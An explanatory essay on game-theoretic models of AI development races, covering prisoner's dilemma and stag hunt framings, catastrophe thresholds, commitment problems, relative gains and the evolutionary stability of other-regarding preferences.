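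If both states make the same choice, the frontrunner wins with probability 1/(1 + e^(−Δ/σ)). A state that races while its rival pauses gains 0.15 on it, but if it wins, there is a 15% chance of catastrophe, compared with no chance if the winner had paused.

The 15% is a judgement based on surveys of AI researchers. Roussel and colleagues note that median forecasts of extinction are often around 5%, and that between 38% and 51% of researchers in one large survey put at least a 10% chance on outcomes that bad. They also cite an earlier survey in which respondents gave a 31% chance of a bad or extremely bad outcome. These figures cover the risk from AI in general, but the figure in the model should cover only the extra risk from racing. That could be smaller, since building superintelligence after a pause might still be dangerous.

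They describe σ as uncertainty about whether superintelligence is possible, but in their equations one of the two states always builds it. σ actually measures how much luck affects which state does. The formula is the one Emery-Xu and colleagues use, with σ equal to 1/m, so a high σ means an indecisive race.

Let ℓ be the probability that a state would lose if both made the same choice. A state prefers to pause alongside a pausing rival if

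C ≥ (w/0.15)(1 − e^(−0.15/σ))ℓ − 1,

and it prefers to pause even against a racing rival if

C ≥ (0.85w/0.15)(e^(0.15/σ) − 1)ℓ − 1.

These two conditions, applied to each state, divide the possibilities into four regions. In Preemption, the only equilibrium is for both to race. (The prisoner's dilemma falls in this region but doesn't fill it.) Trust is a stag hunt, where both may race or both may pause. In Safe Harmony, the only equilibrium is for both to pause. In Subversion, the frontrunner pauses and the laggard races. For a winner-takes-all race (w = 1) with σ = 0.1, the formulas give these ranges of C:

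| Gap | Preemption | Trust | Subversion | Safe Harmony |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Below 1.6 | 1.6 to 8.9 | None | Above 8.9 |
| 0.1 | Below 2.8 | 2.8 to 4.3 | None | Above 4.3 |
| 0.2 | Below 1.4 | None | 1.4 to 3.6 | Above 3.6 |

In Roussel and colleagues' model, a mutual pause becomes possible at parity once a catastrophe is 1.6 times as bad as a safe win is good. The small model above requires a ratio of 5.7 at the same 15% risk. Most of the difference comes from the value of a pause. Each state in Roussel and colleagues' model keeps its even chance of winning when both pause, so a mutual pause is worth 0.5, which alone lowers the ratio to 2.3. The rest of the difference arises because a state racing alone wins only 82% of the time.

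Subversion arises because racing helps a laggard more than it helps a leader. At a gap of 0.2, the frontrunner wins 88% of the time if both pause. Racing while the laggard pauses would raise that only to 97%, and almost every win would then carry a 15% chance of catastrophe. Racing alone raises the laggard's chance of winning from 12% to 38%. The overall risk is then about 6%, lower than if the frontrunner raced alone, because the laggard's AI can cause a catastrophe only if the laggard wins.

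If C is 2, the laggard expects 0.21 by racing and 0.12 by pausing. Knowing that the laggard will race, the frontrunner still expects 0.51 by pausing and 0.45 by racing. Pausing lowers its chance of winning to 62%, but makes those wins safe. The weakest teams in Armstrong and colleagues' model were the least careful for a reason similar to the laggard's, since their own recklessness could rarely hurt them.

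Roussel and colleagues describe Preemption as dominant when the states are neck and neck. Their formulas complicate this, because in the table Preemption extends to 1.6 at parity but to 2.8 at a gap of 0.1. A mutual pause is easiest to sustain when the states are exactly level, provided they trust each other. With a small gap, the laggard is more tempted to break the pause, and the frontrunner isn't far enough ahead to tolerate that.

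At parity, cutting the winner's advantage from 1 to 0.7 halves the cost at which a mutual pause becomes possible, to about 0.8, and doubling σ has almost the same effect. Roussel and colleagues think the room for a moratorium is limited but growing, because experts, governments and the public have become more worried about losing control of AI.

### What winning is worth

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue against racing, though they don't use a formal model. They start by granting the four premises, then ask what a country would gain by winning. They list five kinds of catastrophe that racing makes more likely: AI that escapes human control, misuse of AI by the people who control it, a preventive war, smaller disruptions that add up to a collapse, and a gradual transfer of power to AI systems. Technical work on making AI do what its developers intend directly addresses only the first. Preventing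 the others depends on measures such as laws, treaties and institutions, which develop too slowly to keep up with a race.

They argue that racing also makes safety research less useful. Much of that research is meant to detect when a system has become too dangerous, which helps little if competition keeps the developer from stopping. If development goes twice as fast, researchers also have half as long to study each generation of systems before the next one replaces it.

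They then question the second premise. AI may improve in many small steps, so that a country one step ahead could not dominate its rival. It might need to be many steps ahead, and the rival could prevent this by stealing the model or sabotaging the project. If AI improved fast enough to create such a lead, the leading country might lose control of it, and then no country would have the advantage.

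Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum illustrate their argument by changing the payoffs one at a time. They start with a prisoner's dilemma in which T is 4, R is 3, P is 2 and S is 0. The dangers of racing lower P to 1. Doubts about a decisive advantage lower T to 3, so racing alone is no longer better than mutual restraint. The benefits of cooperating raise R to 5, which makes the game a stag hunt.

They say that only the order of the payoffs matters, and lowering P from 2 to 1 doesn't change that order, so their long argument about catastrophic risk doesn't change the game. The change comes from their doubts about domination and their hopes for cooperation. The risks would matter if they also lowered T, which seems reasonable because a country that races alone can destroy both itself and its rival. Lowering T for this reason gives the threshold W/(W + D).

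Katzke and Futerman's *The Manhattan Trap* (2024) reaches a similar conclusion by considering the prize. According to Roussel and colleagues, it calls the race a trust dilemma, or stag hunt, because racing maximises the threats of great-power conflict and loss of control. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite it for the danger of preventive war: a country that expects AGI to let its rival dominate it has a reason to attack before the AGI is ready. The small model treats q and W as independent, but on this view they rise together, so believing in a bigger prize doesn't necessarily make racing more attractive. The argument depends on the rival noticing in time and being willing to fight.

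None of this shows that a country should hold back if its rival is certain to race, and Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum take no position on that case. They deny that any rival is certain to race, and argue that racing makes a country's rival more likely to race too. Writing in 2025, they thought that the United States and China weren't yet in a real race to AGI, and that acting as if they were could start one.

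### A shared cost that matters only before the race

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a 2025 RAND report by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, reaches a less definite conclusion than its title suggests. In its model, two countries each choose between a baseline pace and an accelerated one that puts less effort into reducing risk. The first to reach AGI gets a payoff of A and the second gets B. If only one accelerates, the other still reaches AGI first with probability x, which is less than one half. If one or both accelerate, both countries' expected payoffs fall by c.

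Against a careful rival, accelerating raises a country's expected share of the prize by (0.5 − x)(A − B) but incurs the cost c. The game is therefore a prisoner's dilemma if

(0.5 − x)(A − B) > c,

and a stag hunt (which they call a coordination game) if c is greater. With A = 10, B = 2 and x = 0.2, the gain is 2.4. An expected cost of 1 gives a prisoner's dilemma and a cost of 4 gives a stag hunt.

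If the rival accelerates, the country again gains 2.4 by accelerating, but it loses c either way, so accelerating is better however large c is. This follows from the assumption that a second racer adds no danger, which Abraham and colleagues list among the model's limitations. Suppose instead that the first country to accelerate causes a loss of 1 and the second adds another 4. Each would accelerate if the other didn't and hold back if it did, so the game would be chicken. Abraham and colleagues consider chicken unrealistic in their model, but this seems a fairly natural way for it to arise.

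In a repeated version of the game, the countries each choose a pace and stick to it over many rounds, with AGI arriving in each round with probability z. Until then, they earn interim returns from ordinary AI. Mutual care is an equilibrium if z times the net gain from accelerating alone is less than (1 − z) times the extra interim return from staying careful. In the example with a cost of 1, the net gain is 1.4. If z is 10%, careful development has to earn at least 0.16 more per round than accelerating alone would, and if z is 50%, it has to earn at least 1.4 more. This condition is hard to meet because a developer that moves faster would normally expect to earn more before AGI arrives.

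The condition is easier to meet if the countries can respond to each other, for example by answering any acceleration with permanent acceleration. If they can, and AGI is unlikely to arrive in any one round, the condition holds whenever two careful countries earn more per round than two accelerating ones. The threat works only if each country can tell what the other is doing.

### When a worse catastrophe deters nobody

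In the models so far, rivals hold back more easily when a catastrophe would be worse. But in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, the finance researcher David Tan finds that a worse catastrophe widens the "suicide region", where players deploy AGI despite an expected loss.

In Tan's model, AGI is worth V and works with probability π. The leader pays I to deploy it, and the follower gets a share f of its value. If it fails, both lose D. Their expected payoffs are

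- leader: (1 − f)πV − (1 − π)D − I
- follower: fπV − (1 − π)D.

The catastrophe term is the same in both, so it disappears when a player compares leading with following. Leading is better whenever V is greater than

I/((1 − 2f)π).

Deploying is worthwhile in its own right only if the leader's payoff is positive, which requires V to be greater than

(I + (1 − π)D)/((1 − f)π).

The suicide region lies between these two values of V. Suppose the winner takes everything (f = 0), π is 0.8 and I is 1. A player would rather lead than follow if AGI is worth more than 1.25, whatever D is. Deploying is worthwhile in its own right only above 3.75 if D is 10, and only above 26.25 if D is 100. The region widens as D grows because only the upper boundary rises. (The paper subtracts the upper boundary from the lower one here, which reverses the sign, but its conclusion is correct.) For society as a whole,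 V should be even higher than the upper boundary before anyone deploys, because the two players would lose 2D between them in a catastrophe.

At V = 3 and D = 10, the leader expects −0.6 and the follower expects −2, so each would rather lead than follow. But both would get 0 if neither deployed, which makes the example a stag hunt. Tan's analysis leaves out this outcome, and its payoff for the follower assumes that the rival deploys.

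In the simplest case, where I and f are both 0, the suicide region is the same set of cases as the stag hunt. Deploying then has a negative expected value when (1 − π)D is greater than πV. Since 1 − π is the probability of doom, this happens when that probability is above V/(V + D), which is the earlier doom threshold with V in place of W.

Tan recognises that he differs from Abraham and colleagues in what he assumes about the rival. He says they model the choice before a race begins, whereas he models a race already under way, in which the rival accelerates by default. That may describe the real situation, but it's an assumption, and his equations don't show that two players who were both waiting would start to race. His model uses continuous time, but he gets both boundaries by comparing payoffs at a single moment and leaves the best time to deploy for future research. A full analysis might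 support him, because if each player expected the other to deploy as soon as it became profitable, each would have a reason to deploy slightly earlier, and both could stop waiting.

Roussel and colleagues also disagree with him about a rival that is certain to race. In their model, a state that pauses can still win against a racer, and its AI is then safe. At parity with σ = 0.1, pausing against a racer lowers the probability of catastrophe from 15% to about 12%. If a catastrophe is bad enough, this reduction outweighs the lost chance of winning, which is why Safe Harmony exists. Tan's follower can't reduce the danger, and neither can a careful country in the RAND model if its rival accelerates. So the disagreement is about whether a player expects its rival to wait, and whether its own restraint makes anyone safer if the rival doesn't.

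Tan's result is stronger when each player thinks it is more careful than its rival. If a player believes its own AI would work with probability π₁ and its rival's with probability π₂, it sees an extra benefit from leading of D(π₁ − π₂), where D is the loss from a catastrophe. Tan calls this benefit the saviour premium. With D = 100 and probabilities of 0.8 and 0.7, the premium is 10, enough to justify a deployment cost of 1 even if AGI had no other value. A worse catastrophe therefore makes racing more attractive to such a player. Both players can reason this way, although at most one can be right. By the same formula, a developer that thought its rival was more careful would have a reason to let the rival go first.

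Tan concludes that a "warning shot", a serious but survivable AI disaster, wouldn't by itself slow the race and might speed it up. This conclusion also depends on the rival being certain to deploy. In a stag hunt, a disaster that everyone saw could give each side a reason to expect the other to stop.

Tan proposes two remedies. The first is to require developers to post collateral that they forfeit if they deploy AGI without independent safety certification. The collateral would have to be 2D to make deployment match what is best for society. Tan admits that nobody could post that much against extinction, although smaller amounts would still help. The second remedy is to guarantee the follower a share of the gains. In the example with I = 1 and π = 0.8, the share that makes deployment match what is best for society is 40% if D is 10 and about 49% if D is 100. An equal split removes any reason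 to go first. Tan thinks monitoring would calm the early stages of a race, when each side could see that the other was far from AGI, but might set off a sprint near the end unless the two had already agreed to share the prize.

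## What it means for a player's preferences to change

In the small model of two countries racing to AGI, a higher probability of doom, a greater dread of doom or a smaller prize could each turn a prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt. Only the greater dread is a change in a country's preferences, though people might describe any of the three that way.

### Rankings, beliefs and material payoffs

Suppose a developer that used to want to race now wants to pace, provided its rival does too. There are three possible explanations:

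- Its preferences changed, so it ranks the same outcomes differently. (An outcome here can be a gamble with known odds.) It used to accept a 5% risk of disaster for the sake of a large profit, and now it refuses.
- Its beliefs changed. It would accept the same gambles as before, but it now thinks the risk is 15% rather than 5%.
- Its material payoffs changed, perhaps because a new competitor has cut the profit from winning. It wants the same things and sees the same danger, but there is less to win.

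In the small model, a country prefers a mutual pause to racing alone if qD is greater than (1 − q)W, where q is the probability of doom, D is how bad doom is and W is how good winning is. The table starts with a country that prefers to race and changes one number at a time, and each change alone makes it prefer the pause.

| Change | Expected gain from racing alone | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|
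| None (q = 5%, D = 9, W = 1) | 0.95 | 0.45 |
| Preference: D rises to 27 | 0.95 | 1.35 |
| Belief: q rises to 15% | 0.85 | 1.35 |
| Material payoff: W falls to 0.4 | 0.38 | 0.45 |

An outsider can often check whether the prize has shrunk, but telling a new preference from a new belief is much harder. Expected utility, the standard rule for choice under uncertainty, multiplies the value of each outcome by its probability and adds up the results. A country that thinks doom is 5% likely and sets D at 27 therefore makes the same choice as one that thinks it is about 14% likely and sets D at 9, whatever the size of the prize. Economists often measure beliefs separately by offering bets, but that method doesn't work for doom because nobody could collect the winnings.

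Other evidence can help distinguish a change in preferences from a change in beliefs. A belief should change when relevant evidence arrives, such as a failed safety test, and change back if the test turns out to be faulty. A new chief executive or president may rank outcomes differently from the last one without having learned anything new. A developer that has come to dread disasters in general should also worry more about pandemics, whereas one that has only come to believe AI is more dangerous has no reason to. None of these signs is conclusive, because new leaders usually bring new beliefs too, and a near miss can change what people want as well as what they expect.

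Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, draws similar distinctions for states. He separates how vulnerable a state is from how vulnerable it feels. The feeling depends partly on how much the state will give up for extra security, which is a preference, and partly on whether it expects others to cooperate, which is a belief. He also describes the American argument over a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb. Opponents thought the United States could safely let the Soviet Union take the lead for a while, and supporters thought this would make catastrophe "all but certain". Both sides presumably wanted the country to survive, so they seem to have differed mainly in their beliefs.

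It matters whether a player's beliefs, material payoffs or preferences have changed, because they respond to different things. Evidence about the danger can change a belief, and a fine can change a material payoff, but neither necessarily gives the player a reason to change their preferences.

### When players care about each other's payoffs

One simple kind of preference change is for a player to start caring about what happens to its rival. Take the prisoner's dilemma in which T is 5, R is 3, P is 1 and S is 0, and suppose each player now adds a times its rival's material payoff to its own. The payoffs become

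- T = 5
- R = 3 + 3a
- P = 1 + a
- S = 5a.

Pacing is now better against a racing rival if 5a > 1 + a, which means a > 1/4. It is better against a pacing rival if 3 + 3a > 5, which means a > 2/3.

| Weight on rival's payoff | T | R | P | S | Game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 3 | 1 | 0 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| 0.5 | 5 | 4.5 | 1.5 | 2.5 | Chicken |
| 0.8 | 5 | 5.4 | 1.8 | 4 | Harmony |

The material payoffs are the same in every row. Between 1/4 and 2/3, each player cares enough to give way to a rival that is certain to race, but still prefers to race if the rival gives way. Above 2/3, pacing is the dominant strategy.

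Other prisoner's dilemmas change in a different order. With the payoffs that Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum start from (4, 3, 2 and 0), a weight between 1/3 and 1 produces a stag hunt. As the weight rises, mutual pacing becomes better than racing alone before pacing against a racer becomes worthwhile, because a player who paces alone gives up more in this game and the temptation to cheat is smaller. *From Tragedy to Win-win* (Bruns, 2018) describes this route from a prisoner's dilemma to a stag hunt and then to a game in which the players' interests are fully aligned. Greater concern for a rival can therefore leave two players needing either to settle who gives way or to trust each other, depending on their starting payoffs.

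All this assumes that both players' preferences change. If only one acquires a weight of 0.8 in the first example, it paces and its rival races. Its material payoff falls from 1 to 0, while the rival's rises from 1 to 5. The next section covers whether such preferences can survive competition.

### When players care about being ahead

A player can also come to mind its rival's success. Take the stag hunt in which T is 3, R is 4, P is 2 and S is 0, and suppose each player subtracts b times its rival's payoff from its own. The number b is its relative-gains weight. (Enmity in Armstrong and colleagues' model is similar, but applies only to a rival's success in building the AI.) The payoffs become

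- T = 3
- R = 4 − 4b
- P = 2 − 2b
- S = −3b.

Once b is above 1/4, a player does better by racing alone than by pacing together with its rival. Racing was already the better reply to a rival who races, so it is now dominant, and the game is a prisoner's dilemma. For example, at b = 0.5, T, R, P and S are 3, 2, 1 and −1.5. At b = 1 they are 3, 0, 0 and −3, so the game is zero-sum and the players have nothing to negotiate about.

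Weights below 1/4 leave the game a stag hunt but make it harder to pace. A player should pace only if it thinks the probability that its rival will pace is above

(2 + b)/(3 − 3b).

This rises from 67% when b is zero to 78% when b is 0.1 and 92% when b is 0.2, so a little rivalry can start a race between players who would both still prefer to pace together.

### The debate about relative gains

In the 1980s and 1990s, scholars of international relations argued about whether states think this way. Liberals held that states pursue absolute gains, meaning whatever benefits them overall. Realists, who emphasise that no world government exists to protect one state from another, replied that states want to gain more than their rivals do, which often prevents cooperation.

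Snidal (1991), in *Relative Gains and the Pattern of International Cooperation*, found that the realist conclusion that relative gains impede cooperation holds in fewer cases than people had supposed. It holds between two states, but relative gains matter much less if the game without them isn't a prisoner's dilemma, and less still if there are more than two competitors.

The stag hunt above shows that they can still matter in a game that didn't start as a prisoner's dilemma. A player there prefers to cheat once its weight exceeds (R − T)/(R − S), which was only 1/4 because the payoff from racing alone was almost as high as the payoff from mutual pacing. If the payoff from racing alone were 2.5 instead of 3, the weight would have to exceed 3/8.

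The number of competitors can change what a deal is worth. Suppose two developers can make a deal that gives each a gain of 2, and each cares only about its lead over its average rival. If there are no other developers, the deal is worth 2 − 2 = 0 to each of them. If there is a third developer who gets nothing, the deal is worth 2 − 1 = 1 to each partner, because both pull ahead of the outsider. A pause might have the opposite effect, because two developers who pause together could fall behind a third who doesn't. Snidal's result is therefore less reassuring for a pause than for a trade deal.

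Grieco, Powell and Snidal (1993) debate the point in *The Relative-Gains Problem for International Cooperation*. Grieco, defending the realist side, objects that Snidal's assumptions let him avoid the realist argument. He considers Powell's model constructive but objects that it leaves out other important reasons for states to be sensitive to relative gains.

Powell questioned what the two sides were arguing about. He proposed that a state's concern with relative gains might result from how dangerous its situation is, which would make that concern something to explain rather than assume. *'Absolute Gains or Relative Gains' Kind of Misses the Point* (2024), an essay by a university teacher of international relations, explains his reasoning by comparison with economics. Economists assume that firms maximise profit in both competitive markets and monopolies, and they attribute differences in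 the firms' behaviour to their circumstances. Realists and liberals instead made different assumptions about what states want, so evidence about what states do couldn't easily settle their dispute.

Extending the stag hunt shows how this might work. Suppose each player cares only about its own total, but every point of lead today lets the leader take k points from its rival later. Mutual pacing still gives 4 and a mutual race still gives 2, because nobody is ahead. Racing alone now gives 3 + 3k, and pacing alone gives −3k. If k is above 1/3, the game is a prisoner's dilemma. An observer might conclude that the players had a relative-gains weight of k/(1 + k), but their preferences haven't changed, and the apparent weight would vanish if the leader could no longer use its lead against its rival. A government that fears a rival's decisive strategic advantage may be in this position. In that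 case, limiting what the winner can do to the loser would be more useful than trying to make the two governments like each other.

The essay also argues that every gain is relative, because two states dividing a good can't both get a larger share of it. But both states can gain by avoiding a shared disaster.

### Whether classical theory can handle changing preferences

In *Realism, Game Theory, and Cooperation*, Jervis (1988) complains that game-theoretic work on cooperation between states takes their preferences as given and doesn't explore how those preferences form and change. Some critics might go further and claim that classical game theory cannot deal with changing preferences at all. Whether that is right depends on whether the players can foresee the change.

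In the late 1960s, the economist John Harsanyi developed the standard way to model uncertainty about another player's preferences. The modeller lists the types a player might be, each with its own payoffs, and gives each type a probability. The player's type is then drawn at random according to these probabilities. The player learns its type, but the other players know only the probabilities.

Suppose that developers come in two types. A careful developer has the payoffs of the stag hunt, so it paces only if it is more than two-thirds sure that its rival will pace. A driven developer has the payoffs of the prisoner's dilemma, so it always races. If only 60% of developers are careful, two careful developers who don't know each other's type will race, although both would prefer to pace together. Talking may not help, because a driven developer also wants its rival to pace and so has a reason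 to claim to be careful.

Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, uses types to explain why states sometimes fight when a settlement would be better for both. State A demands a share of some territory, and state B either accepts or fights. Only B knows how costly war would be for it. Suppose the territory is worth 1, A has an even chance of winning, war would cost A 0.1, and B's cost is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 0.4. Demanding 0.5 would guarantee peace, but A does better on average by demanding 0.65, even though B will then fight 37.5% of the time. Fearon proves that letting B announce its cost first doesn't reduce the risk of war, at least if A doesn't randomise its demands. This is because every type of B would like A to think it is ready to fight.

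Learning a rival's type can also end cooperation. *War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell, 2006) describes how Britain and France made larger and larger concessions to Germany in the 1930s while they were unsure what Hitler wanted. A few days before the war, the British Foreign Secretary, Lord Halifax, wrote of Hitler's ambitions in the east that "I don't see any way of accommodating him". On Powell's account, Britain went from making concessions to fighting because it had become surer that it faced an opponent it wasn't willing to satisfy, not because its own preferences had changed.

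Harsanyi's method also covers preference changes that players can foresee. If a careful rival might get a driven leader before it chooses, the probability of this plays the same role as the share of driven developers. A careful developer will race if that probability is above one third.

For changes over a longer period, the modeller can use a stochastic game, in which payoffs depend on the current state of the world, such as which party is in government or how alarmed the public is. The players' moves can affect the probability of each possible next state. A developer could therefore account for the chance that a near miss would make its rival's government more cautious. If a player disagrees with what it will want in the future, the modeller can treat its present and future selves as two players, the first of whom may try to restrict the second's choices.

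None of this works for a change that nobody has thought of. Players in Harsanyi's framework revise their probabilities with Bayes' rule, the formula for updating beliefs on evidence. It can shift probability between types on the list, but it can't add a type. If a rival's leaders come to want something that wasn't on the list, the modeller can write down a new game, but the players in the old game had no way to prepare for the change. Adding a type called "something else" is only a partial solution, because the modeller still has to decide what that type wants.

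Classical theory can therefore handle foreseen changes but not real surprises. Part of Jervis's complaint applies even to foreseen changes. A modeller can include a 30% chance that a driven leader takes over, but the 30% has to come from outside the model, and the model doesn't explain why leaders come to want what they do.

### Deals with a partner who will change

Expecting a partner to change can ruin a deal before any change happens. Fearon calls this a commitment problem, in which both sides would prefer some deal to a fight, but at least one will have a reason to break it and no one can enforce it. He notes that mistrust between states is usually attributed to motives that are hidden or might change. In his own account, motives are known and constant, and mistrust can arise simply because power is shifting.

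Suppose two developers have 10 units of value to share this year and 10 next year. The leader can race now and secure 13 of the 20, which leaves 4 for the laggard and wastes 3. A deal that gave the leader 14 and the laggard 6 would be better for both. But the laggard is catching up, and by next year it will be able to secure 8 of that year's 10 by racing. It won't accept less than 8 then, whatever it promises now. The most it can credibly offer the leader is all 10 this year and 2 next year, a total of 12, so the leader races.

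Powell gives a general condition for this kind of failure. Let M₁ and M₂ be what the laggard and the leader can each secure by racing now, M₁′ what the laggard will be able to secure next year, B the value of everything there is to share, and δ the weight both give to next year compared with this one. A deal is impossible if

δM₁′ − M₁ > B − (M₁ + M₂).

The left side is the shift in power, and the right side is the surplus from not racing. In the example, with δ = 1, the shift is 4 and the surplus is 3.

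For two states on the brink of war that care about the future almost as much as the present, Powell's condition becomes Δ(1 − d) > d, where Δ is the increase in the rising state's chance of winning and d is the fraction of the prize that a war would destroy. If a war would destroy 20% of the prize, the other state will attack if Δ is more than 25 percentage points.

*Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, a post on the forum LessWrong, applies Fearon's argument to superintelligence and concludes that there is a significant risk of pre-emptive war before one state develops it. Powell's formula suggests that this risk depends heavily on whether superintelligence would give a decisive strategic advantage. A state that expects its chance of winning to fall from 50% to zero would attack if war destroyed less than a third of what was at stake. With an expected fall of 10 percentage points,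 it would attack only if war destroyed less than about 9%.

A possible change in a partner's preferences can also undermine a deal. Jervis pointed out in 1978 that leaders committed to the status quo cannot bind their successors, or even themselves, because minds and values can change. Powell gives the inability of one Congress to bind another as an example of the same problem. Suppose a developer can delay a product this year in return for its rival's delay next year. The developer gets 4 if the rival keeps the deal, 0 if the rival breaks it, and 2 if the developer refuses and races. If new leaders will take over at the rival and break the deal with probability h, accepting is worth 4(1 − h), so the developer should refuse if h is above one half. This is true even if the rival's present leaders are sincere, because new leaders may decide whether to keep the deal.

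The remedy depends on whether power or preferences are expected to change. A rising power can sometimes save a deal by limiting its own future strength. In the two-year example, if the laggard could cap what it will be able to secure next year at 6, it could credibly offer the leader 14. Fearon notes that European powers that gained territory sometimes let their rivals make compensating gains, which reduced the incentive for a preventive war. If the worry is that a partner's preferences will change, the partner needs to make the deal hard for its successors to undo, for instance by passing a law that takes a large majority to repeal.

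### Whether a change of preferences makes anyone better off

It can be unclear whether a player is better off after its preferences change, because the game does not determine whether to use its old ranking of outcomes or its new one. In the prisoner's dilemma where only one player came to care about its rival, with a weight of 0.8, that player went from a mutual race to pacing alone. It is worse off by its old ranking, because its material payoff fell from 1 to 0, but better off by its new ranking, because it now values pacing alone at 4 and a mutual race at 1.8. The new 4 should not be compared with the old 1, because they are on different scales.

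The old and new rankings sometimes agree. If both players acquire the weight of 0.8, they both pace, which is better than a mutual race by either ranking. If two players who were pacing in the stag hunt acquire a relative-gains weight of 0.5 and start to race, they are worse off by either ranking. If that weight is 1 instead, the rankings disagree again. The players are worse off than before by the old ranking, but not by the new one.

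Changes in belief are easier to judge than changes in preference, because a belief can be mistaken. If a developer puts the risk of disaster at 5% and then learns that it is actually 15%, it can make better choices by its own standards. No measurement could show in the same way that the developer was giving its rival's payoff the wrong weight.

Material payoffs are a fixed standard, but by that standard, a player's generosity is a loss even when the player is glad to have been generous. For AI races, the probability of disaster is often more useful, because much of the risk falls on people who aren't players. A race with a 5% chance of disaster is safer for them than one with a 15% chance, however the developers' preferences have changed.

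## Models in which preferences evolve or are chosen

A player who comes to care about its rival may pace itself while the rival races, which lowers its own material payoff. Such concern could die out if investors abandon developers who do badly and newcomers copy those who do well. Economists have found that whether it does depends mainly on whether rivals can see it.

### The indirect evolutionary approach

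Most of this work uses the indirect evolutionary approach, which the economists Werner Güth and Menahem Yaari introduced in 1992. *Preference Evolution under Partner Choice* (Wang and Wu, 2026) summarises it in three steps: preferences shape behaviour, behaviour determines material payoffs, and material payoffs determine which preferences spread. Players act to satisfy their preferences rather than to maximise their material payoffs, and the modeller then checks what material payoffs players with those preferences receive.

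Preferences can spread by imitation as well as by biological reproduction. In Heller and Mohlin's *Coevolution of Deception and Preferences* (2019), each newcomer picks an existing player to imitate and is more likely to pick a successful one. Heller and Mohlin assume, as most papers in this literature do, that players adjust their behaviour much faster than the mix of preferences changes. A preference is stable if, once nearly everyone has it, a few newcomers with a different preference do no better.

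A player's preferences can affect what other players do, as well as the player's own choices. A player who tries to maximise their own material payoff may therefore end up with a lower one than a player who wants something else.

### A worked example

Bester and Güth (1994), in *Is altruism evolutionarily stable?*, ask whether a concern for others can survive when players who have it compete with players who don't. In their game, two players each choose an amount x, and player i's material payoff is

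xᵢ(k·xⱼ + m − xᵢ),

where m is positive and k is between −1 and 1. If k is positive, each player benefits when the other does more, as two developers might if each published safety research that the other could use. If k is negative, each player loses when the other does more, as two firms do when they sell into the same market.

Suppose each player maximises its own material payoff plus a times its rival's. Its best choice is then

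xᵢ = (m + k(1 + aᵢ)xⱼ)/2,

so when its rival does one unit more, it changes its own amount by k(1 + aᵢ)/2.

To find the stable weight, suppose both players have the same weight a and choose the same amount x. One player's weight then changes slightly, which leads that player to raise its amount by a tiny ε.

- The direct effect on its own material payoff is a loss of ε·a·k·x. (If a were zero, it would already have been at its selfish optimum, and a tiny change would have cost it nothing.)
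- The rival responds by changing its amount by ε·k(1 + a)/2, and each unit of that is worth k·x to the first player.

At the stable weight these cancel, which gives a = k(1 + a)/2, or

a = k/(2 − k).

The stable weight is 1/3 when k is 0.5 and −0.2 when k is −0.5. A player with a negative weight is spiteful, because it will give up some of its own payoff to reduce its rival's. The table shows material payoffs when m is 12.

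| k | Player's weight | Payoff against a selfish rival | Payoff against a rival with the stable weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 64.0 | 66.9 |
| 0.5 | 1/3 | 64.3 | 67.5 |
| −0.5 | 0 | 23.04 | 22.44 |
| −0.5 | −0.2 | 23.14 | 22.50 |

For each k, a player does better with the stable weight than with a weight of zero, whether its rival has the stable weight or a weight of zero. When k is 0.5, two altruists get 67.5 each, which is more than the 64 each that two selfish players get. When k is −0.5, two spiteful players get 22.5 each, which is less than the 23.04 each that two selfish players get. Spite is then like racing in a prisoner's dilemma, except that the players differ in their preferences as well as their actions.

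A player with too much concern still does worse than the others. When k is 0.5, a player with a weight of 1 among players with a weight of 1/3 gets 64.8, while the others get 67.5 when they play each other.

In this game, k determines both whether one player's action helps or hurts the other and whether the other responds by doing more or less. The sign of the stable weight depends on the response, because the equation a = k(1 + a)/2 sets the weight equal to the rate at which the rival follows the player's own changes. Suppose instead that x is a developer's speed, which hurts its rival, and that each developer speeds up when the other does. If one developer slows down, its rival does too, so some concern for the rival benefits the developer. But if the rival would respond by going faster, concern harms the developer, and a little spite helps it by making the rival back off. Economists call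 these two cases strategic complements and strategic substitutes, and they resemble the stag hunt and chicken, respectively.

*Evolutionary Stability of Other-Regarding Preferences Under Complexity Costs*, a paper from the research group Center on Long-Term Risk, describes later extensions of Bester and Güth's result. Friedel Bolle and Alex Possajennikov extended it to include spite in 2000. Heifetz, Shannon and Spiegel, in *The dynamic evolution of preferences* (2007), found that in a much wider class of games, the distinction between complements and substitutes partly determines whether altruism or spite spreads.

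### When rivals can't see what a player wants

All of this assumes that the rival knows the player's weight. A rival that doesn't know the weight can't respond when it changes, so only the direct loss remains. That loss disappears only when a is zero, so selfish preferences do best.

In 2007, Eddie Dekel, Jeffrey Ely and Okan Yilankaya studied this limit for every possible preference, not just weights on a rival's payoff. According to Wang and Wu, the 2007 study found that only efficient outcomes can survive if players see each other's preferences perfectly, and that self-interested behaviour is robust if players can't see them at all. Bester and Güth's stable outcome is not efficient. With k at 0.5 and m at 12, altruists with the stable weight each choose 9 and get 67.5, but they would get 72 each if both chose 12. Newcomers who chose 9 against established players and 12 against each other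 would get the usual 67.5 in most meetings and 72 when they met each other. Economists call this the secret handshake. The weight of 1/3 is therefore stable against other weights, but not against every preference a newcomer might have.

A prisoner's dilemma shows that players who prefer to cooperate can do better than purely self-interested ones even if preferences are only occasionally visible. Suppose a player gets 5 for racing against a rival who paces (T), 3 if both pace (R), 1 if both race (P) and 0 for pacing against a rival who races (S). Some players are racers, who want only their material payoff, and the rest are matchers, who prefer to pace if their rival paces too. If everyone can see everyone's preferences, two matchers can pace together and get 3 each, while every other pair races and gets 1 each. Matchers therefore do better on average, however rare they are. If nobody can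 see preferences, a matcher who paces does worse than a racer would against the same rival, getting 3 instead of 5 if the rival paces and 0 instead of 1 if the rival races. But suppose that a pair of players see each other's preferences 10% of the time, and that matchers race whenever they can't see. Two matchers then average 1.2 each, and everyone else still gets 1.

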